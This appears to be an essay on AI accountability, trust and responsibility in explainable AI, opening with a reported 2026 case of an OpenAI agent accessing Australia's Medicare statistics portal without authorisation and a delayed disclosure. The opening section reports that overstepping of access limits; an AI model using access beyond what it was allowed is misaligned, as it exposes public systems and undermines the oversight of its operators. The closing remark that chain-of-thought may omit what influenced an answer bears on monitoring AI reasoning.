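In 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, and that investigators did not believe at that stage that it had accessed personal information.

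Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, while the agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

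OpenAI was accountable, not its AI agent. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it internally, so it had no customer or supplier to blame. It had to answer for both the unauthorised access and the delay in reporting it.

Several forums demanded an account. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, on 6 October. A government review also examined the incident.

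OpenAI admitted the unauthorised access and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon told the committee the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also said that the response "was not good enough". In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was close to an acknowledgement with a partial excuse, the novelty of the situation. It was not a justification, because Kwon conceded the fault.

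Shoemaker's objection might protect OpenAI from being held accountable for the access, if nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Kiener would reply that the company could have taken precautions earlier, and the agent was in fact running without the safeguards that public models usually have. The delay doesn't raise this problem, because people at OpenAI decided on it.

The standard was clearer for the access than for the delay in disclosing it. In October the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, so there was an existing law to apply. But Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI incidents, so the forums judged the delay against a general expectation of promptness. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber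 incident* found the timing and method of disclosure "inadequate". Those judgements are reasonable, but a judge in the security researchers' sense could not have reached them, because no rule set a deadline for disclosure.

Authority recognition was weak at first for the same reason. OpenAI chose when to report and whom to tell, and Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. The first account Australia received was therefore close to Mulgan's grace-and-favour reporting, and interrogation came only in the following weeks.

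OpenAI chose most of the early consequences it faced. It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The government aimed its measures at future incidents. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty. It also announced an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and planned "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

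Kowald and colleagues describe the "accountability cube", a tool for scoring cases like this. It rates accountability as high when there is much information, intensive discussion and ample opportunity to impose consequences. By late November the Medicare case would have scored well on information and discussion, with public hearings and almost 100 pages of correspondence. But the cube measures how much information a forum receives, not when it arrives, so the score would not reflect the 83 days that caused much of the anger.

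The government was also an actor, since it had to answer for the nine days before the news reached the prime minister's office. Its review was a poor forum for that question. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia among the agencies that helped conduct the review, so the agency was partly answering to itself. Outsiders could judge better from the tabled correspondence, which became public because Senator Fatima Payman requested it.

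PM&C found that the government's incident procedures suited malicious attacks but were not designed for a novel incident of this kind. If so, officials may have followed every step and still failed to alert the right people. In that case, it would be unfair to blame anyone, and the solution would be to rewrite the procedure.

A reporting deadline would make the company's side easier to judge, but its effect would depend on when it started to run. Suppose the law had required a report within three days of a company documenting an incident. OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, and its email would have been at least 26 days late. The weeks between the breach and that record would not have counted, so a company that searched its logs less often would have had longer to report.

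## Trust as a goal of explainability

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI pledged to rebuild trust. Researchers who develop explanations for AI systems often name trust as a goal too, and the idea is older than the term "explainable AI". *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) says that the builders of expert systems in the late 1970s and early 1980s wanted explanations to test their programs and to gain users' trust.

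In 2016 DARPA, a US military research agency, launched a programme to develop AI that people could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote this aim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and object that it leaves out other purposes. They surveyed about 400 papers and tabulated nine goals that researchers pursue through explainability. Several authors regard trustworthiness as the primary goal, but the table lists only nine papers under it, compared with more than 100 under informativeness, which roughly means giving people the information they need to connect a model's output to their own decision.

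Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also warn against calling a model explainable because it induces trust. A lender could gain a refused applicant's trust with a warm, well-written letter that reveals nothing about the score. People can also trust a system without any explanation, as when they trust a navigation app because it usually gets them to their destination.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) has a similar table of the benefits that more than 100 publications expect from explainability, including accountability and responsibility. Trust has by far the longest entry, with 78 sources. Of these, 67 offer no empirical test, two found that explanations helped, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. The entry describes the goal as calibrating "appropriate trust". The table lists trustworthiness separately, as something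 regulators want to assess and increase.

Some recent work conflates trust with trustworthiness. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, want to explain every stage of building a model, from the data to the checks on its quality, partly so that more people will trust and adopt AI. They define trustworthiness as a system's ability "to be trusted by the user". By that definition, a lender could make a scoring model more trustworthy by advertising it. Other researchers have moved away from such broad goals. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes a recent shift towards what particular groups of people need from an explanation.

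### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever someone might trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, points out that trust benefits the person who places it only if it is well placed. Misplaced trust can still benefit a swindler. One of her examples is Bernard Madoff, the fund manager who stole billions from clients who trusted him, many of them professionals. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim" and that the aim should be to place and refuse trust intelligently. This requires judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

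In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust and trustworthiness for AI. In their account, trust always concerns a specific commitment, which they call a contract even if it is unwritten. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept that they are vulnerable to what it does.

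In the loan case, a loan officer might care about the contract that the scores predict repayment, because a wrong score could lead to a default. The applicant cares about a different contract, that the model will not deny them a loan they deserve. A model could meet the first contract fairly well but fail the second for seasonal workers. An applicant who has no choice about being scored might not trust the model at all in this sense, because they may be exposed to the risk without accepting it.

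Reliance usually means acting on a system's output. A loan officer might rely on a score they privately think is worthless, only because their manager forbids overruling it. Jacovi and colleagues instead use the word to mean trust in machines that people don't think of as having intentions.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people follow a system they should question, and too little leads to disuse, where they ignore a system that would help. Calibration improves how people use a system, but as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes, a user's ability to evaluate an AI system does not make the system more accurate.

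Jacovi and colleagues also call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Suppose a loan officer trusts a good scoring model because its screen looks professional. The level of trust happens to be right, but it would stay the same if the software company put a worse model behind the same screen. Their proposed test is roughly to measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

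### Three premises

The literature on explainable AI often mentions trust but, as Jacovi and colleagues complain, seldom says how explanations are supposed to lead to it. The usual argument seems to be:

1. Explanations help people understand an AI system.
2. People who understand a system trust it more.
3. More trust in AI systems is good.
4. Therefore explanations are good, because they increase trust.

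The first premise is true only of some explanations and some audiences. Preece and colleagues describe pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. These can be hard for ordinary users to interpret, and may make a system look so alien that users trust it less. An explanation that seems convincing may only confirm what its reader already believed, so Preece and colleagues recommend including counterfactuals.

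People can also think they understand an explanation when they don't. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest checking what people can do with it, for instance by asking them to predict a model's output for a new case. The refused applicant scored 3 with two years at the current address. If asked what the score would have been with three years, an applicant who understands the formula will answer 4. A correct answer is better evidence of understanding than a rating of how clear the letter was.

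The second premise fails when people understand a system and dislike how it works. A seasonal worker who learns that the lender favors applicants who have lived at one address for years has a good reason to trust it less. Jacovi and colleagues think an explanation produces trust only if the reader understands the model's real reasoning and that reasoning fits what the reader already considers good reasoning. A person with no views about how to predict loan defaults may therefore understand a simple model perfectly and still have no grounds for trusting it.

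Trust also has sources other than explanations. In a project in Vienna, residents helped create a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. According to *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), the participants appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but their trust came mostly from knowing that researchers rather than a company had made the tool.

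Atf and Lewis tested the link on a larger scale in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305 records and kept 90 studies. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that explainability is associated with roughly 4% of the variation in trust. They call the relationship "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results, but only "weak" is correct on the scale they use.

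The studies behind the average also disagree a lot, since about 78% of the variation between their results was more than chance would produce. Atf and Lewis sometimes write as if explanations caused the extra trust, which a correlation can't establish. Sixty of the 90 studies used surveys or questionnaires, which measure how much people say they trust a system, not whether it deserves that trust.

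Atf and Lewis review a study by Ayoub and colleagues of a model for detecting COVID-19 misinformation. Explanations raised people's trust more for false claims than for true ones, and Atf and Lewis worry that explanations may encourage people to rely on false information. But the participants were rating their trust in the model's predictions. If the model had correctly labelled those claims as false, trusting it more was an improvement. A trust score therefore means little without knowing whether the model was right.

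### When more trust does harm

The third premise has some support in practice. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) review 329 papers and describe trust as a driver of AI use and distrust as a barrier to it. They mention medical imaging, where AI could help but doctors and patients have been slow to accept it. Whether overcoming distrust there is worthwhile or harmful depends on whether the systems work.

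Suppose a scoring model gives the loan officer 100 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. The officer is sceptical and overrules 20 of the wrong ones and 5 of the 70 right ones, so the lender makes 10 + 5 = 15 wrong decisions. The software company then adds a fluent explanation to every recommendation. The officer finds the explanations convincing and overrules only 5 of the wrong recommendations and 1 of the right ones, so the lender makes 25 + 1 = 26 wrong decisions. The explanations have increased the officer's trust in the model, and the lender has made 11 more wrong decisions as a result.

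The same explanations could help if the model were better. Suppose only 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong. The sceptical officer overrules 3 of the wrong ones and 10 of the 95 right ones, while the convinced officer overrules none of the wrong ones and 1 of the right ones.

| | Wrong decisions, sceptical officer | Wrong decisions, convinced officer |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong in 30 of 100 cases | 15 | 26 |
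| Model wrong in 5 of 100 cases | 12 | 6 |

The explanations did not help the officer tell good recommendations from bad ones in either case. They only made the officer more compliant, and whether that was an improvement depended on the model. If trust is a goal at all, it has to be the "appropriate" trust that DARPA asked for.

### Experiments on decisions

People's performance with and without AI gives some indication of whether explanations produce appropriate trust, which questionnaires can't show. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how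 widely individual scores spread.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. If explanations had helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, people with AI should have done better with explanations than without them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the person's own skill matters more. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. This is discouraging for explainability, because people tend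 to need explanations most when they can't judge the answer themselves.

The experiments may have given participants too little practice and feedback to benefit from explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found that a typical one had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people who saw explanations did clearly worse than the better of human or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, they did better (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain.

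None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Still, it is plausible, as Berger and colleagues suggest, that people need to see when the AI was wrong before they can learn which explanations to believe. A loan officer has little chance of learning this way, because defaults may come years after the decision and the lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

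Newer evidence on generative AI is more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), and this time the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce). The analysis was exploratory and does not show that the explanations caused the larger gain. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

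If the AI is better than the people using it, they can improve their results just by agreeing with it more often, like the convinced loan officer with the better model. A larger gain over people working alone therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are trusting the AI more intelligently. Across the 171 effect sizes that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), which suggests that people still use its advice badly.

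An experiment on appropriate trust has to count responses to right and wrong advice separately. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 40% to 50%. The explanations are persuasive, but people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If acceptance of wrong advice fell to 30% instead, the explanations would be helping people tell the two apart, as their supporters hope.

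### Explanations for people who check

Explanations can support trust indirectly by helping an expert check a system, even if they do little for the people who use it. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust by proxy. An expert examines the model's reasoning or behaviour, and other people trust the model because of the expert's opinion. The expert does not have to be at risk from the model, just as a teacher can assess students without depending on them. An applicant could benefit from such a check without reading any explanation.

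Langer and colleagues note that developers use explanations to find models that base their results on irrelevant inputs. Suppose an explanation shows a developer at the software company that the scoring model has been treating applications sent at night as riskier. The company could remove the time of day from the inputs and retrain the model. The explanation contributes to trustworthiness here only because someone acts on it. Langer and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and making it fair, and an explanation mostly helps with the first.

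Experts can be too trusting as well. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists, who had some grasp of the mathematics, came to trust models without good reason. But experts can run tests when they suspect a problem, whereas a loan officer usually has to decide on the next application.

Testing might even make explanations unnecessary. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interacting with a system as a black box is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Under this approach, the evaluator specifies a contract, gathers evidence about the model's behaviour and estimates how likely the model is to keep the contract. For the lender, this could mean comparing the model's errors for seasonal and permanent workers. The approach works well when the evaluator knows what to test. But an evaluator would be unlikely to think of comparing applications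 sent by day and by night without some hint that the time mattered, and an explanation can supply that hint.

The public also has to be able to use what the experts find. O'Neill says that polls showed trust falling during two or three decades of efforts to strengthen accountability in public life. She thinks malpractice explains some of the decline, but she also blames reports that the public can't use to judge whom to trust. A technical review of the scoring model would have the same problem if the applicant couldn't tell what the reviewers had checked or who had paid them. If the reviewers found the model unfair to people who move often, a good report would make those people trust the lender less.

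## Responsibility as a goal of explainability

A refused loan applicant may want someone to be responsible for the refusal, even if they have no interest in trusting the lender's model. Researchers often expect explanations to help with responsibility as well as trust. Langer and colleagues' table of benefits lists accountability and responsibility separately, with regulators as the group most likely to want both.

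The accountability entry is about finding out who is accountable, which Langer and colleagues take to mean identifying who is to blame for a mistake. This is narrower than accountability in Bovens's sense. Explanations could help by exposing an error and its cause. For example, if an explanation shows that the refusal depended on a missed payment, the applicant can ask who supplied that record.

We can find out who is accountable only if somebody is. The responsibility entry reflects a deeper worry that, without an explanation, nobody may be. It describes the goal as letting humans "remain responsible" or increasing "perceived responsibility". These aims are different, since a loan officer can appear responsible for refusing a loan without actually being responsible.

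In 2021, little evidence supported either expectation. Only two of the 25 sources under accountability and one of the nine under responsibility included an empirical test.

### Control and knowledge

The worry that nobody may be responsible goes back to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn and act on their own. As Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Matthias argued that such machines threaten the conditions for holding anyone responsible, because their makers and users have less control over them and cannot fully predict what they will do as they keep adapting. If such a machine harms someone, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

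The two conditions for responsibility are control and knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) traces them to Aristotle, who held that an action must originate in the agent and that the agent must not be ignorant of what they are doing. *Owning Decisions*, an article on AI decision support, gives the usual reason for requiring both, that it would be unfair to hold someone accountable otherwise.

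*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. This person controlled the switch but could not have known about the danger, so they are not responsible for the harm.

Aristotle lists the instrument a person is using among the things they can be ignorant of. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have often neglected this kind of ignorance, although it fits AI well. A banker who cannot say why a model recommends refusing credit does not, in a sense, know what they are doing.

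One argument for explainability is that it can restore people's responsibility for their decisions. People are responsible for a decision only if they know what they are doing, and those who follow an opaque model don't know enough. On this argument, an explanation gives them the missing knowledge.

Even if that is right, it deals with only half of Matthias's gap. In high-frequency trading, one of Coeckelbergh's examples, machines trade too fast for people to intervene, and explaining a trade would not give them time to stop it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* quotes the philosopher Santoni de Sio, who considers explainability "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps. The article itself concludes that when an AI system advises a person, avoiding a gap often depends on whether that person can access the system's reasons.

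### Reasons for the person who decides

Baum and colleagues develop the argument with a hiring case. If Herbert, a human resources manager, turns down April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, he is plainly to blame. But if a fully automated system ranks April last for the same reasons, no person has excluded her, so it is hard to say whom she can blame.

They give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. First, a manager who expects to be blamed for a bad decision has an incentive to take care over it. Second, April has a claim that the victim of a natural disaster lacks, because people set up and used the system that wronged her. She should be able to resent one of those people and demand an apology and amends.

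The people who built or bought the system are the obvious candidates for responsibility. Baum and colleagues call this responsibility indirect, because it would come from an earlier fault, such as failing to stay informed. They doubt that anyone will often meet the conditions for it. So many people contribute to a system that it can be unclear who was at fault, or whether anyone was. Careful testing may still miss a harmful output that arises from an unusual combination of features. And if the system is the least biased one anyone could have designed, its makers and buyers may have done nothing wrong, even though April was treated unfairly.

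Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision in many high-stakes cases. They allow exceptions, for instance if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers but leave no time to hand over control with an explanation. If Herbert makes the final decision and his screen shows only "reject", he knows that he is rejecting April but may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. He is then responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. To be responsible for both, he needs an explanation of the recommendation when he decides.

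The recommended explanations give the system's reasons, which the person can weigh against their own. They are especially useful when the person and the system disagree. Suppose the loan applicant brings a letter from their bank confirming that the missed payment was a recording error. If the loan officer's screen shows only "refuse", the officer can't tell whether the letter matters, because the model might have recommended refusal even without the missed payment. If the screen also shows that the missed payment took 3 points off the score, leaving a total of 3, the officer can work out that the correct score is 6 and would have no excuse for still refusing the loan.

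Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that a bank employee who endorses an opaque recommendation acts as an instrument of the AI system, because the only reason the employee could give is that the AI recommended it. An explanation lets the employee adopt or reject the reasons behind the recommendation.

### Reasons for the person affected

Coeckelbergh's main contribution is to include the people affected by a decision. Responsible people must be able to answer someone who reasonably asks "Why?" A banker who cannot explain a refusal therefore fails in two ways, by not knowing what they are doing and by being unable to give the applicant a reason.

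In this account humans owe the explanation, and technical methods matter only because they help humans give it. This makes the task easier in one way, because people seldom give each other the complete causes of what they did and instead select what the other person wants to know. Coeckelbergh thinks we should probably not ask more than this of people who use AI, and suggests asking those affected what kind of explanation they need. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* draws on Coeckelbergh's approach but argues that some demands for answers from devices themselves are also worth satisfying.

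If responsibility requires knowledge, a lender that doesn't understand its model may not be responsible when it refuses someone a loan. For Coeckelbergh, the same lender has acted irresponsibly, because it owes the applicant an answer and can't give one. His argument protects the applicant better, since the lender can't use its own ignorance as a defence. But it makes explanation a duty of people who are already responsible, so it doesn't show that explanations make them responsible.

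### A model the lender knows it cannot assess

Taken strictly, the argument from knowledge implies that a lender, for example, could reduce its responsibility by replacing a formula it understands with a neural network it doesn't.

Ignorance is a poor excuse for harm when someone has chosen to remain ignorant. A pharmacist who hands out pills from unlabelled jars can't know which customer will fall ill, but is still responsible when one does. A lender that uses a model it knows it can't assess is in a similar position. It can foresee that the model will wrongly refuse some applicants, even if it can't foresee which ones.

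This is indirect responsibility, and the doubts that Baum and colleagues raise about it are weaker here because one lender decided to use the software on applicants, however many people wrote it. Baum and colleagues' example of the best possible system is harder to answer. A lender that tested several models, compared their errors for different groups and chose the best may not be to blame for a mistake that no test could have predicted, but it would still owe the applicant an answer and a correction.

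Users of an opaque model can also learn something about it from testing. According to Baum and colleagues, to be responsible, people must be aware, or able to be aware, of what they are doing, its probable consequences, its moral significance and the alternatives. A loan officer could know from tests that about 5 in 100 of the model's refusals are wrong, that a wrong refusal may make someone lose a home, and that a second review is possible. Brand and Nannini are therefore too harsh on an employee who follows a well-tested model, because the model's record is a better reason than "the AI said so".

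The officer cannot learn from the tests whether this refusal is one of the 5. Baum and colleagues point out that the tests can also miss discrimination, because developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and overall statistics can look fine while a group is at a disadvantage. Explanations are most valuable for responsibility in those cases, or when the officer has information the model lacks.

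### When the explanation arrives

An explanation can inform a decision only if it comes before it. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application on Monday and the software company explains the applicant's score on Friday. The explanation comes too late to inform the officer's decision, but it may reveal that the refusal was a mistake and help identify who caused it, so it can still serve the purpose Langer and colleagues give in their entry on accountability.

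If the model only makes a recommendation, a post hoc explanation may still reach the officer before they decide, but if the system makes the decision itself, the explanation comes too late to inform anyone's choice.

The officer also needs the power to act on what they learn. An officer who has to process 60 applications an hour and needs a manager's signature to overrule the score has very little control. Adding explanations to the screen would make this officer look more responsible without making it easier to overrule the score.

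### Blame in the wrong place

Baum and colleagues present a human in the loop as an "easily detectable" candidate for responsibility. That is an advantage only if this person is at fault. They mention the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash as the most salient candidate, though not the only one. She was later the only person held criminally liable.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, and the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system. Lima and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that users may absorb responsibility from designers because users are closer to the harmful decision.

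Lima and colleagues think that post hoc explanations can also misdirect blame by making the system itself appear to be at fault. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who sees blame as a response to the reasons behind what someone did. A system that gives reasons for its decisions therefore looks like something people can blame. It may also seem more capable and intentional than one that gives none, and research on human judgement links both qualities to greater blame.

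This is awkward for explanations that give reasons. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a talk abstract by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, argues that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's output by the system's own practical reasons. Three of them also wrote the 2022 paper that recommends such explanations. If they are right, "the system refused you because of a missed payment" may be a good explanation, but it still makes the system sound responsible for the refusal.

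An explanation can also make affected people appear to have had more control than they did. A loan applicant's counterfactual explanation might read, "With a monthly income of €3,000, you would have been approved." This is true, but it makes the refusal sound like the applicant's own doing, even though the software company chose the weights and the lender set the threshold. It also gives no real control to someone who can't earn another €1,000 a month. Lima and colleagues make the same point about telling people they were refused a loan because they had too little collateral.

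Designers may encourage these impressions because they choose what an explanation includes. Lima and colleagues worry that designers could use explanations to make scapegoats of the algorithm and the people it affects, or to persuade governments that stricter regulation is unnecessary.

These claims are about whom people see as responsible, and a lender is no less responsible when an applicant blames its software. People's perceptions still matter, because an applicant who blames the software may never complain to the lender or a regulator. Lima and colleagues add that public opinion influences the law, but their 2022 paper did not test whether explanations change whom people blame.

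### Experiments on blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with a total of 1,153 US residents recruited online. Participants read a short story about a harmful AI decision and rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user deserved. The "user" was the organisation that deployed the system.

In the first experiment, a technology firm's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. One group of participants saw no explanation, a second read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the system rejected her because she is a woman.

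The second experiment used a story set in a hospital. Taylor arrives with symptoms of a heart attack, and an AI system classifies her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gives no explanation, cites her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cites her gender. After eight hours, she either sees a doctor and gets medication, or dies. The third experiment repeated this design with more variation, including stories about kidney failure and discrimination by race.

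The table shows how strongly the type of explanation affected blame. The measure is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the type of explanation accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

| Experiment | Participants | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 209 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.08 |
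| Hospital | 406 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Hospital, with more variation | 538 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Almost all of the effect came from the discriminatory explanations, which increased blame for the developer most and for the user somewhat less. When Lima and colleagues pooled the three experiments, ordinary explanations did not change blame for the AI system, the developer or the user. This counts against both the hope that explanations direct blame to humans and the fear that they direct it to machines.

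How much participants blamed the AI system depended most on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those whose comments treated the machine as a proper target gave it about 1.8 points more blame, while those who rejected the idea gave it about 1.4 points less. Participants who blamed the machine also blamed the developer slightly more, by about 0.3 points.

The experiments did not test two of the worries. Nobody asked participants how much blame Taylor deserved, so the results don't show whether explanations shift blame to affected people. The stories also had no equivalent of the loan officer who approves a recommendation, so they can't show whether explanations turn such a person into a moral crumple zone. The effect of explanations on blame may also depend on the setting. These explanations were single, simple statements about a stranger's case, and an earlier study that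 Lima and colleagues cite found that people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake.

It is encouraging that people hold developers and users to account when they learn of a discriminatory reason, but this also gives companies a motive to hide such reasons. A lender whose address rule hurts seasonal workers could mention only missed payments in its letters to them, and those letters might be entirely true. Lima and colleagues recognise this danger, but note that developers would have to choose their explanations deliberately, since merely having an explanation did not reduce blame.

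### Explanations that keep people in view

The 2022 paper recommends that designers ask, before building a system, whether it needs explanations at all, and that they prefer readable models to post hoc explanations. It also recommends testing explanations on the people who will use the system or be affected by it, to check that they don't come away with a false sense of control. It proposes that the law settle in advance what designers and users must each do, so that neither can pass responsibility on later. After the experiments, Lima and colleagues also suggested joint and several liability as a starting point, because participants tended to blame the developer and the user together.

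Another proposal is that explanations should include a statement that the system has no agency or intentions. The third experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Some participants read that the AI system had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely changed how autonomous they thought it was, so adding a sentence to a refusal letter may also have little effect.

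Readable models are more promising. A developer who can see that one missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 3 points has to decide whether that is reasonable before anyone applies for a loan. The explanation then informs the developer's choice of weights, which is hard to present as the system's own choice. An explanation also avoids most of the objection if a loan officer receives it before the decision and has the time and authority to disagree, because it then helps the officer decide rather than justifying the machine's decision to the applicant afterwards.

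An explanation written for the applicant after the decision can also avoid the objection if it describes what people did. The lender could write: "We refused your application because your score was 3 and we require 5. The software company that supplies our scores decided to deduct 3 points for a missed payment. If our record of your payments is wrong, our lending manager can correct it and approve the loan." The arithmetic is the same as in a letter that begins "The system has determined", but the applicant knows who made each choice and whom to ask about it.

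## What an explanation does not establish

A letter can explain the loan refusal well by naming the lender's and the software company's choices, but the applicant can't tell from the letter whether it is true. Even a true letter may describe a decision that nobody can justify, or leave out careless work by the people who built and used the model.

### Whether the explanation is true of the model

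An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the result. The applicant's sum, 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, is faithful, but a post hoc explanation of a neural network may not be. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it.

Post hoc methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same result. Suppose the lender's neural network would approve this applicant only if they had no missed payments and had lived at their current address for at least four years. The applicant has missed one payment and lived there for two years, so the network refuses the application.

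One method is to change a single fact at a time and check whether the answer changes. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and a recent address, and either is enough for a refusal. Removing only the missed payment, or adding only two years at the address, still leaves a refusal, so by this method neither fact mattered.

SHAP, a widely used method, divides a result among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over the possible orders of adding them. In this case, the starting point is an applicant the network would approve, with no missed payments and four years at the address. If the missed payment is added first, it turns the approval into a refusal, and the shorter stay then changes nothing. In the opposite order, the shorter stay causes the refusal. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes half of the refusal to each fact.

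Both answers are accurate, but they are based on different definitions of importance. Martens and colleagues complain that researchers often pick some definition of importance and then develop algorithms to calculate it, without asking what the reader needs to know. In this case a counterfactual would help the applicant most, because it would show that both facts have to change.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared popular explanation methods on the same predictions and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed tended to settle these differences with rules of thumb.

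Even a single method can give inconsistent results. Three inputs can come into play in 6 orders and 20 inputs in about 2.4 quintillion, so SHAP usually has to estimate its averages from a random sample. Martens and colleagues point out that two runs on the same model and data can therefore produce different lists of important inputs. At least one of those lists must be wrong, and the applicant would normally see only one.

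Counterfactuals are easier to check, since anyone with access to the model can enter the altered facts and see whether the answer changes. But a counterfactual can pass this test and still mislead. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. It deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she were a man. They warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability" while the true reasons go unexamined.

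### Reasons that a language model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a lender used such a model, the applicant could read this reasoning in ordinary English, without SHAP or a counterfactual search. However, the reasoning is also text that the model generates, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

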